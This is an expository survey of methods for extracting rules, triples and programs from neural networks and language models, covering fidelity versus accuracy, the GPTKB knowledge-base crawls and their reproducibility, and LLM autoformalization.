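# Extracting symbolic representations from neural networks: from their outputs and from their internals

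## What is extracted, by which route, and how the result is judged

Extracting symbolic representations from a neural network means restating what it has learned in a form that people can read and a computer can process, such as facts, logical rules, decision trees, automata (machines that step between a finite number of states) or short programs. The network stores what it has learned as numbers, sometimes billions of them, and no single number has to mean anything. An auditor might extract symbols to find out whether a credit model relies on gender, an engineer to find the kinds of input that a classifier gets wrong, and someone building a database to collect facts that a language model learned from its training text instead of typing them in by hand.

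The work goes back to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around small networks and added a routine that wrote out logical rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to that routine. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 extraction methods but found working software for only 27.

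### Weights, units, layers and activations

A neural network consists of many small calculators called units. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is the unit's activation for that input. More loosely, an activation is the number, or list of numbers, that any part of a network computes for a given input. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer produces the answer, and each hidden layer in between computes its activations from those of the layers before it. Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay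 fixed and store what the network has learned, while the activations differ from input to input.

One very small example is enough to try out both ways of extracting a rule. Take a single unit with three inputs a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. The weights are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 and the bias is −3. The unit fires, meaning that it outputs 1, when

1.9a + 2.1b + 2.0c − 3 > 0

and outputs 0 otherwise. With a = 1 and the other two at 0, the left side comes to −1.1 and the unit stays at 0. There are only eight possible inputs. A person who cannot see the weights can try all eight, and a person who can see them has four numbers to reason from, and each of them can arrive at a rule. In a real network the inputs to most units are the activations of other units, which carry no names such as "age" or "smoker", and there are far too many possible inputs to try.

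### How a language model turns text into probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take a stretch of text and compute a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. A program first cuts the text into tokens, and the model replaces each one with a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training, along with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them in two steps. In the attention step, the model computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance. In the feed-forward step, ordinary units of the kind described above process each position separately.

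After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model generates all its text one token at a time. After "The capital of Austria is", a competent model puts most of the probability for the next token on "Vienna". A separate sampling procedure picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers even with the same weights, so any one answer is only a sample from the model's output distribution.

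### What makes a representation symbolic

Numbers are symbols in a loose sense, so Ciatto and colleagues use a stricter definition. A symbolic representation must have three things: a set of symbols, a grammar that lets people combine them (in principle without limit), and a meaning in the domain for every symbol and every permitted combination. The vectors inside a network don't meet these conditions. They have a fixed length, so they can't be combined into longer expressions, and in a distributed representation a single entry means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. (In a local representation each number has its own meaning, like the "age" column in a table of patients.) For practical purposes, a symbolic representation is a description built from discrete elements with fixed meanings and explicit rules for combining them.

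The common forms are rules, decision trees, programs and triples. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) illustrates a rule with "if age is over 60 and the person smokes, then risk is high", and a path through a decision tree with a test on cholesterol followed by one on blood pressure. Its toy program starts a score at 0, adds 2 for fever and 1 for cough, and returns "true" if the score reaches 2. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true, so "at least three of these five symptoms" replaces ten separate combinations joined by "or". A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Vienna, capital of, Austria), and a large collection of linked triples makes a knowledge graph.

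Ordinary prose is a borderline case of symbolic representation. Ciatto and colleagues accept human-readable text as the output of an extraction, but words change meaning with context, and no explicit rule determines which conclusions follow from a sentence. An English explanation becomes symbolic in the stricter sense only once someone has turned it into triples, rules or code.

A language model reads and writes symbols, but it does not necessarily have symbols inside. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) distinguish a symbol, which is a mark, from the concept it refers to. They assume that brains and deep networks encode both as activity spread over many units, so "peach" would have one pattern for the written word and another for the fruit. This is a working assumption, not a finding about any particular model. If it holds, someone who finds a pattern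 that goes with the word "peach" still has to determine whether it encodes the word or the fruit.

### The two routes and the access they need

Output-based extraction obtains symbols only from a network's outputs, while model-based extraction obtains them from its weights and activations. The choice between the two often depends on whether a person has access to those weights and activations.

The most limited access is to text alone, such as a file of things a language model has written. A person can collect its statements into triples but cannot ask a follow-up question. A person who can choose the inputs and see the answers can change one condition at a time, or run thousands of cases through the network and fit a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the answers. Auditors call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell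 and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access, which includes weights, activations, gradients (how the output would shift with small changes in the weights or inputs) and the freedom to train the model further. Model-based extraction needs the weights and activations, or at least an interface that computes on them. The paper describes such an interface, which lets an outsider run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters.

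Token probabilities fall somewhere between a model's text and its internals, and Casper and colleagues count them as grey-box access. For extraction they are still outputs, but they carry more information than the text, since a model that puts 51% on "Vienna" and a model that puts 99% on it may write the same word. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial providers return probabilities for the few most likely tokens and others return none, in which case one has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. Outputs can also reveal limited information about a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that inferred architectural details of a model, such as the width of its hidden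 layers, from the probabilities it returned.

For the most capable proprietary models, outsiders are mostly limited to the output-based route. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often restrict external evaluators to querying the model and reading its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box user also cannot study a system's components separately. If the provider filters the model's inputs or outputs, the user sees the joint behaviour of model and filter, and an extracted rule such as "refuses questions about X" may describe the filter alone.

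The distinction between the routes is older than language models, and the literature on rule extraction has its own words for it. They come from a classification that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995, and El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, still use them:

- Pedagogical methods treat the network as an oracle. They put inputs to it, record the answers and look for rules that map one to the other. This is output-based extraction.
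- Decompositional methods write a rule for each hidden and output unit and then chain these rules together until they lead from the inputs to the answer. They assume that each unit behaves more or less like a switch after training, with discrete activation values. This is model-based extraction.
- Eclectic methods examine the units but write rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. They draw on both kinds of evidence, and since they need the internals, they have the access requirements of the model-based route.

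Nearly half of the 132 methods in the review by Ciatto and colleagues are pedagogical, because such a method works on any predictor, while a decompositional method works only on one type of network and sometimes only with a particular number of layers. Zhou reports that researchers had to add a fourth class to the old scheme for methods that derive automata from recurrent networks (networks that feed their own earlier activations back in). The scheme also assumes a network trained for one task with a fixed set of possible answers, so it has no obvious place for querying a general language model for facts.

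The term "model extraction" regularly causes confusion because it sounds like model-based extraction but often means output-based extraction. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use it for fitting a decision tree to the answers of a model they treat as a black box. By the definitions used here, this is output-based extraction of a surrogate, because the only evidence is the model's outputs. Readers who meet the phrase in a paper therefore need to check what evidence the method used to know whether it examined the model's internals.

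### Three things the symbols may describe

Access to a network determines what evidence is available, but not what the extracted symbols describe, and papers and their readers easily misunderstand each other on this point. Suppose that a language model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The triple (Sydney, capital of, Australia) is false as a description of the world but correct as a record of what the model states. Asking the model about two hundred countries could also yield the rule "where the capital is not the largest city, the model tends to name the largest city", which describes the model's input-output behaviour, not geography. One could also look for the parts of the network that retrieve city names and describe how they produce the answer "Sydney", which would be a description of the internal computation.

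| What the symbols describe | Output-based extraction | Model-based extraction |
|---|---|---|
| The world, as the model states it | Reaches it directly, by asking | Reaches it only where someone can decode a fact from activations or weights |
| Input-output behaviour | Reaches it for the inputs tried, and by generalisation beyond them | Reaches it if the descriptions of the parts combine into one of the whole |
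| Internal computation | Cannot establish it | Can reach it, subject to tests by intervention |

The "cannot" in the last row of the table is a logical limit that asking more questions would not remove. One program may add two digits by counting upwards, and another may look the sum up in a stored table of a hundred entries. Both give the same answer to every question, so nobody can tell from the answers which program is running. The same problem arises with the three-input unit. Doubling its weights and bias, to 3.8, 4.2, 4.0 and −6, leaves the sign of the sum unchanged for each of the eight inputs, so a person who has tried all eight knows the unit's behaviour completely but still cannot say what its weights are.

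A language model may also produce text about its own internal computation, for example when someone asks how it arrived at "Sydney". That text is still output, and checking whether it is true requires separate evidence.

A network's weights do determine its behaviour, because anyone who has them can run the network. But a complete unit-by-unit description of a large network would be as unreadable as the weights, and a shorter one would leave things out.

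In 2004, Zhou drew a related distinction between extraction *using* neural networks and extraction *for* neural networks. The goal of the first is to find good, readable rules for a task, such as diagnosing a disease, with the network as a tool. The goal of the second is to understand the network itself. Zhou objected that researchers pursued both goals at once and judged their results by a mixture of measures suited to different goals.

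### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an extracted description is right about the world or the task. Fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network. Write h(x) for the correct answer to input x, N(x) for the network's answer and R(x) for the answer of the extracted rules. Over a set of test inputs, then,

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

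fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

Zhou argues that the rules' accuracy can conflict with their fidelity to the network. When the network gets an input wrong, the rules either repeat the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or avoid it, which lowers their fidelity. If the rules are more accurate than the network, as several researchers had found theirs to be, raising fidelity to 100% must lower accuracy to the network's level.

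When accuracy and fidelity are measured on the same inputs, the rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by at most 1 minus the fidelity, because only inputs where the rules and the network disagree can contribute to the difference. For example, if the network is right 90% of the time and the rules have 95% fidelity to it, the rules are right between 85% and 95% of the time.

An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why accuracy on the true labels and agreement with the network have to be reported separately. They trained a neural network to identify the origin of wines from chemical measurements, and it scored only 0.795 against the true origins. (The score is F1, which for a given class combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true members the model finds.) The tree they fitted to the network's answers scored 0.755 against the true origins but 0.913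 against the network. The tree is a poor wine classifier but a respectable account of what the network does, and Bastani and colleagues say explicitly that they aimed for agreement with the model, however poor the model.

Zhou concludes that researchers should ignore fidelity when they extract rules *using* a network, and ignore accuracy when they extract rules *for* a network. The first recommendation seems right, but the second needs a qualification. Zhou treats faithful reproduction of a network's behaviour as the way to understand its working mechanism, yet each of the two adding programs would reproduce the other's behaviour with 100% fidelity even though they work differently. Fidelity is evidence about behaviour. Testing for causal faithfulness, which means that a description names the parts and steps that produce the behaviour, requires interventions inside the network.

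### How fidelity misleads

Fidelity can be nearly useless even as a measure of behaviour. Suppose a network screens 100 payments for fraud and flags 3 of them. The rule "never flag" agrees with the network on the other 97, so its fidelity is 97%, but it contains no information about what the network looks for. A second rule that flags the network's 3 payments and 3 others also disagrees with the network on 3 payments, so its fidelity is also 97%, even though it catches everything the network flagged.

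This problem is easy to fix by reporting agreement separately for each answer the network can give. On the flagged payments, "never flag" agrees with the network in 0 of 3 cases, and the other rule agrees in all 3. A paper that reports fidelity should at least also report the fidelity of always giving the network's most common answer. If that baseline is 97%, a surrogate with 98% fidelity is only slightly better.

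Some errors also do more harm than others, and the percentage of cases in which a tree matches the network doesn't reflect this. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree chose the same move as the controller in 86.8% of test cases, and a tree from a standard learning algorithm did so in 83.8%. When the trees had to balance the pole themselves, their tree received an estimated reward of 190 and the standard tree 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller. Presumably the standard tree made errors at moments when a wrong move could not be corrected.

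Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen to test it. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box evaluation in general inherits the biases of the people who design the queries. If every test input for the three-input unit happens to have c = 0, a description that leaves out c can reach 100% fidelity, even though the weight on c is about as large as the other two.

### Coverage, size, comprehensibility and reproducibility

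Coverage is the share of inputs for which an extracted description gives any answer (El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it completeness), and a fidelity figure means little without it. If a set of rules applies to 60 inputs out of 100 and agrees with the network on 57 of those, its fidelity is 95% on the inputs it covers, or 57% if uncovered inputs count as disagreements. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one is reported. Many rule lists end in a catch-all ("otherwise, low risk") and so have full coverage by construction, but the inputs that no other rule covers still get only a default answer. Coverage is harder to measure for facts extracted from a language model, since nobody has a list of everything the model could state.

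Size can be measured by the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule, the number of nodes in a tree or its depth, or the number of lines in a program. Smaller representations usually have lower fidelity. For the pole-balancing controller, a tree of 7 nodes earned a reward of about 152, compared with 190 for the tree in the main comparison, which could have up to 31 nodes. But the smaller tree could be summarized in one sentence about when to push the cart to the right.

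Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use the description. Researchers commonly measure it by size because size is easy to compute, but a small description can still be hard to understand. Stan and colleagues stress that symbolic form does not by itself make a description understandable. Comprehensibility also depends on the logical form of the rules, how the conditions are grouped and named, and whether the reader works with the terms used. For example, a doctor could not use a five-line rule about "hidden unit 212", because doctors don't work with that term. Researchers can measure comprehensibility directly by testing whether people can predict the network's answers from the description, but Stan and colleagues found few such studies.

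Reproducibility is the degree to which a repeated extraction gives the same result. The older literature uses the term consistency for a narrower property, which holds when rules extracted after different training sessions classify the same test cases in the same way. Two very different rule sets can therefore count as consistent if they agree on those cases. Consistency also mixes variation from the extraction with variation from the training, because retraining produces a new network, for which different rules may be correct. Anyone who reports reproducibility should therefore state whether they repeated the questions to one unchanged model, the extraction from it, or the training as well.

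Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict students' grades, using ten random divisions of the same data, and extracted one readable tree from each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. They also measured how much each forest's prediction changed with the gender label. The change was 0.31 to 0.70 grade points (out of 20) for the seven forests whose trees mentioned gender, and 0.11 to 0.32 for the other three. Much of the variation among the trees therefore reflected differences among the forests rather than an unreliable extraction method.

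## Collecting facts from a language model's answers

Facts are the easiest symbols to obtain from a language model, because anyone can ask for them and write the answers down as triples. The largest collections of such triples come from GPTKB, a project at TU Dresden and partner universities. Its researchers have asked OpenAI's models about millions of people, places and works and stored the answers as triples in a searchable knowledge base.

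### From fill-in-the-blank tests to open questions

Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, first proposed treating a language model as a store of facts. Their test set, LAMA, contains about 50,000 items, many of them fill-in-the-blank sentences derived from existing triples. For example, (Vienna, capital of, Austria) can be turned into "The capital of Austria is ___" to test whether the model fills in "Vienna".

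Such a test measures how much of an existing list a model can reproduce, but it can't reveal anything outside that list. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues call this an availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), because experimenters only find knowledge on topics they thought of beforehand. When they didn't specify which facts a model should state, it produced 342,000 triples about the historical significance of things, 84,000 about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies. Wikidata, a volunteer-built knowledge base that researchers often use to write test questions, had no relation for any of the three.

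The alternative is an open request, such as "Tell me everything you know about M.L. King". Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, built a benchmark from such requests about 10,000 entities. It measures what they call "stated knowledge"; a model may also hold facts that it does not state.

### The GPTKB procedure

A GPTKB crawl starts from a single seed entity. Hu and colleagues chose the American engineer Vannevar Bush and asked the model for all the facts it could give about him, as a list of triples. In the prompt, they instruct the model to return an empty list for an unknown subject, to include at least one triple with the relation "instanceOf" (which gives the subject's class, such as "person"), and to put each object in its own triple. They also suggest returning 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects, but perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without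 this guidance, the lists varied too little in length, even though Einstein should get many more triples than most people.

The next step is to find new entities among the objects of these triples. A named entity such as "MIT" can become the subject of another request, but a literal, which is a plain value such as "1890", cannot. Hu and colleagues had the model itself sort the objects because existing software for this task expects whole sentences, not short labels. In their early attempts, poor filtering let the crawl drift into translations and other linguistic knowledge.

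Every new named entity then goes through the same two steps. The crawl proceeds in layers, finishing all entities at one distance from the seed before starting on those one step further away. From Bush, it reached MIT after one step, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. Hu and colleagues stopped after ten layers, having asked the model about 5.8 million entities. For half of them, it returned an empty answer.

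The raw triples contained 788,000 different relation names, among them "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", which all mean the same. To merge such duplicates, a program converts each name into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of names with similar meanings. It then goes through the names from the most to the least frequent and compares each with all the more frequent ones. A name merges into its nearest neighbour if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the name is:

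threshold = 1.4 × log(frequency of the name) / log(frequency of the most common name), limited to the range 0.75 to 0.95

Suppose the most common relation occurs three million times. A relation that occurs 100 times then merges at a similarity of 0.75, one that occurs 10,000 times needs about 0.86, and one that occurs 100,000 times needs 0.95. Rare names are therefore much more likely than common ones to be merged into another name. The procedure reduced the number of relations to 567,000 and the number of classes from 103,000 to 4,715.

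Hu and colleagues merged duplicate entities only if they were people. They compared people with the same birth date and merged two of them if their names were similar and 30% of their triples were identical. Other duplicates remained, so the river Elbe appears under five names, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with a length of 1,091 km.

### One name for several things

One name can stand for two different things, and merging similar names does not solve this problem. Munich, for example, is both a city and a 2005 film, and a crawl that identifies entities by name puts the facts about both into one entry. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, therefore moved entity matching into the crawl. In their version, GPTKB 2.0, every entity has an identification number, a label, a one-sentence description and a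 list of aliases.

When a new triple such as (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) arrives, a program looks up the five existing entities whose labels are most similar to the new name. A model reads the triple together with the labels and descriptions of these candidates, and picks one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it picks a candidate, the new name becomes an alias of that entity. If it picks "none of the above", a model writes a description based on the triple, and the new entity is then compared with entities that have exactly the same label. This is necessary for labels like "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entities share in the finished knowledge base. All later requests for facts include the description, so a request about the film Munich should not return facts about the city.

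The difference has a large effect on counts. The eurozone has 21 members, but a version of the knowledge base that identifies entities by name alone lists 365, and GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each type of decision by hand. The procedure was right in 98 cases when it merged a mention into an entity with the same name, and in 91 when it merged two different names. One of its mistakes combined two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart. All 100 pairs it kept separate despite a shared name were distinct, and 95 of 100 entities had no duplicate among the 20 most similar names.

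### Scale and cost

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, had meanwhile repeated the original procedure with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Duration | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500, with trial runs |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
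| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 for facts and descriptions, GPT-5-mini for sorting and matching | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

Wikidata is still far larger, with 1.62 billion statements, but GPTKB is much cheaper to build. Hu and colleagues put the cost of the first version at $0.0001 per correct triple, and they cite an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for hand-built knowledge bases.

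None of the three crawls ran out of entities to ask about. The first two stopped at ten layers. For GPTKB 2.0, the researchers made about a million requests for facts, so more than half a million of its entities appear only as objects in triples about other entities.

### How many of the triples are true

For the first version, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples and entered the subject and object of each into a search engine. They then used another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to check whether the top five text snippets supported the triple. It classified 31% of the triples as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. "Plausible" means that the snippets fit the triple without confirming it, so the share of correct triples could be anywhere from about 31% to 92%.

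GPT-4.1 did better, with an automatic check of the same kind rating 75.5% of 1,000 triples as true and 19.5% as false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found no clear decline in accuracy with distance from the seed. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations. The paper contrasts the overall figure with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and concludes that such tests make models look more accurate than they are. The comparison is loose, though, because in MMLU the model chooses among given answers in academic subjects, whereas in a crawl it has to come up with facts about obscure villages and footballers itself.

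Ghosh and colleagues also collected 50 triples that they could not verify and sorted them by the kind of error:

- In 32 triples the object was wrong, and usually it was something closely related to the right answer. One triple gives William McKinley as representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he represented the 17th.
- In 9 triples the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent.
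- In 9 triples the relation made no sense, probably because the merging step had combined relations with different meanings. The television series *Connections*, for example, "has method" tt0078588, which is its number in a film database.

Symmetric relations are another weak point. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 16% of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 have a counterpart in the other direction. The crawl might have missed the rest, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13%, and made something up in the others. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model's failure to state the relation when asked about the other spouse, rather than from the crawl.

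The figures for GPTKB 2.0 look much better, at 94.5% true in a manual check of 200 triples and 92.8% in an automatic check of 1,000. But most of this improvement seems to come from a change in the check, because the judges of GPTKB 2.0 saw a description of each subject as well as the triple. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples judged true fell to 80% when the automatic judge had no descriptions. In a preliminary manual check, also without descriptions, the researchers rated 83.5% of 200 triples from GPT-5.1 as true. Measured this way, the gain over GPT-4.1's 75% is modest.

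One reason to show the judge the descriptions is that a triple about "John Martin" is hard to check without knowing which John Martin is meant. Another is that the description is part of the entry. But the same model wrote both the description and the facts, so a confident description may lead the judge to accept a false triple. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The share of false triples depends even more on the judge. On triples without descriptions, a judge with fixed search queries rated 19.9% as false, while two judges that could write their own queries rated 1.7% and 1.4% that way. All three rated between 76% and 84% as true. An error rate for such a knowledge base therefore means little unless the reader knows how the judge searched for evidence.

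All of these checks measure accuracy, but they don't show whether the triples are a good record of what the model states. GPT-4.1 may give the wrong district for McKinley in every run or in only one run out of ten, and in the second case the triple records little more than chance. Telling these cases apart requires repeating the crawl.

### Whether a crawl ends

Repeating a crawl of 100 million triples would be expensive, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They used the GPTKB prompts but restricted them to the topic and left out the merging step. In the base setting, they crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, in English, from the same seed. They set the sampling temperature to 0, at which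 the model should always pick the most likely token.

For Babylon, they then changed one thing at a time: ten seeds, ten languages, ten runs at a temperature of 1, and two runs with each of six models. All the experiments with OpenAI's models cost about $80 in total.

All 30 crawls in the base setting ended on their own, which the large crawls had never done. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities on average, while the series crawls found 163 and the stock index crawls 274. Changing the seed or the temperature did not affect whether the crawls ended.

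Changing the language affected whether a run finished. Seven of the ten language runs did, but the researchers stopped the Italian, German and French ones after 96 hours. These runs kept producing slight variants of existing names, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Each variant counts as a new entity and triggers a new request.

Among the other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70b finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the small European model Teuken 7b did not finish within 96 hours. In that time, Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million triples, mostly invented, compared with fewer than 12,000 for GPT-4.1-mini. It made up Wikidata-style IDs and treated them as entities, and it drifted off topic to Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947. Teuken often broke the required output format and got stuck repeating a syllable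 at the end of a king's name.

A run that has not ended after 96 hours might still end later, so these results do not prove that the models would go on forever. The successful runs do not prove that a crawl of general knowledge would end either, because, as Giordano and Razniewski point out, a single subtopic on which the model keeps inventing names would be enough to keep the crawl going.

### How far repeated crawls agree

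The simplest way to compare two runs is to divide the number of names they share by the number of different names in both together:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Giordano and Razniewski illustrate exact and semantic overlap with two small runs. Run A returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and run B returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one of four distinct names, so their exact overlap is 1/4 = 0.25. But "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" mean the same thing. If they count as a match, two of the three names in A (66.7%) have a match in B and both names in B (100%) have a match in A, so the semantic overlap is the average, 83.3%. In the experiments, two names count as a semantic match if the similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.95.

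The table below gives the results for entities. Its last column is the standard deviation of the number of entities divided by the mean, so a low value means that the runs produced similar numbers of entities.

| Crawls compared | Exact overlap | Semantic matches | Variation in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon, base setting | 0.33 | 58.3% | 0.12 |
| *The Big Bang Theory*, base setting | 0.41 | 61.3% | 0.18 |
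| DAX 40, base setting | 0.51 | 69.0% | 0.13 |
| Babylon, different seeds | 0.33 | 57.9% | 0.10 |
| Babylon, temperature 1 | 0.32 | 57.2% | 0.08 |
| Babylon, different models (finished runs only) | 0.27 | 49.7% | 0.43 |
| Babylon, different languages, translated into English | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.90 |

The model and especially the language matter a lot, while the seed and temperature hardly matter. Errors in the automatic translation account for some of the disagreement between languages, however. Facts about popular entities are also more stable than facts about obscure ones. In the Babylon crawls, the exact overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata.

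The extracted knowledge seems less consistent than Giordano and Razniewski conclude when they call it "consistent but variably expressed". Two runs of equal size with an exact overlap of 0.33 share about half of their entities (2 × 0.33 / 1.33). Semantic matching raises this share only to about 58%, and the share for the stock index only from about 68% to 69%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from entities that one of the runs doesn't contain under any closely similar name.

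A comparison of two Babylon runs supports this. Of the 1,060 entities whose exact names appeared only in the first run, 152 had a semantic match in the second. The researchers examined 20 of the unmatched entities by hand and found that only 5 were spelling variants or near-synonyms. Another 10 were missing because the second run had never reached the entity that led to them. Small differences early in a crawl therefore grow, because an entity that no answer mentions never becomes the subject of a request.

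Individual triples are even less stable. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which only 1,160 appeared in all ten. For Hammurabi, the model returned between 14 and 40 triples per run. For the Celestial Bull, it returned the same 7 triples in two runs and none in the other eight.

Combining several runs, called ensembling, makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that three runs had in common and compared the result with that of three other runs, semantic matches rose from 58.3% to 75%, but only about 560 to 690 entities remained. For the knowledge bases they released, they kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This left 12,738 triples for Babylon, about as many as a single run produces. They did not test whether the stable triples are more often true, and a mistake that the model makes every time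 would pass this filter.

### What such a knowledge base is evidence of

The GPTKB researchers call a knowledge base of this kind an "epistemic twin" of the model, a term that *Epistemic Twins* (2026) develops into a research programme. The term overstates the resemblance, because a triple in GPTKB shows only that the model produced that statement once, in answer to one English request about the subject. A triple that recurs in most of ten runs is good evidence of what the model tends to state. GPTKB gives no references, so a user who needs true facts has to check each triple.

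A missing triple is much weaker evidence. The crawl may have stopped too early or never reached the subject, or the model's list may have been too short to include the fact. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the knowledge in a model. This is reasonable for distinct, true triples, but the raw total also includes duplicates and made-up ones.

The prompt also affects the result. In the first version, 860,000 entities had exactly 10 triples and 66,000 had exactly 50, both numbers that appear in the prompt as guidance. The number of triples for an entity therefore does not measure how much GPT-4o-mini knows about it. "instanceOf" is the most frequent relation because the prompt requires it.

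The statistics also depend on which facts the model mentions. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more males or more females. They marked its answer, more males, as false because GPTKB v1.5 contains 1.16 triples with the gender "female" for every one with "male". But only about 22% of the people in that knowledge base have a gender triple. In the first version of GPTKB, female gender triples outnumbered male ones by almost two to one, while a count by first names found more men (47% against 37%). The ratio may therefore reflect when the model mentions gender rather than whom it has information about, and ChatGPT's answer could well be right.

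Merged triples depend on decisions that the model made separately from its statements or did not make at all. The first two versions merged relations whose similarity passed a threshold, and some of the resulting triples contain claims that the model never made. In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5-mini chooses which entity a statement by GPT-5.1 refers to, so the knowledge base records the joint output of two models. A wrong match can also affect later answers, because the next request for facts includes the matched entity's description. Readers who want to attribute a particular triple to the model should check the answer from before merging. The GPTKB 2.0 website partly allows this by showing each entity's original names, the candidates for each match and the prompt that led to the decision.

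## Having a language model write rules and programs

A triple can record that Ann is a visitor, but not that visitors need an escort if they have no badge. Rules like this require a richer formal language, such as logic, a planning language or code, and language models can write in all of them. Someone might ask a model to translate a company's security policy into logic, or to write down its own rule for approving loans. The translation should match the policy, whereas the loan rule records what the model states, like the triples in GPTKB.

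Such rules are easy to obtain because a language model's output already consists of discrete symbols, so nobody has to work out which numbers in a layer stand for "visitor". Software can check the form of the output, and even guarantee it, but making sure that a well-formed formula means what it should is much harder.

### Choosing a language and a vocabulary

The choice of formal language depends on the program that will use the result. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey systems that pair a language model with such a program. The main options are:

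- First-order logic makes statements about objects using "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). In the systems Logic-LM and LINC, a model writes the formulas and a logic solver works out what follows from them.
- PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes planning problems. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a domain file defines the predicates and the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects, while a problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. In LLM+P, a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
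- In PAL, the model writes its reasoning as Python code and leaves the calculation to an interpreter.
- Proof languages such as Lean express mathematical statements precisely enough for a program to check their proofs.

The next choice is the vocabulary. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, divide it into a list of symbols, a description of what each symbol means, and background assumptions such as "no cube is a tetrahedron". Their example is "Every student passed some exam". The single predicate PassedSomeExam(x) is enough to translate this sentence, but not another sentence that mentions a particular exam or a grade. Anyone translating a whole document should therefore settle on a vocabulary before starting.

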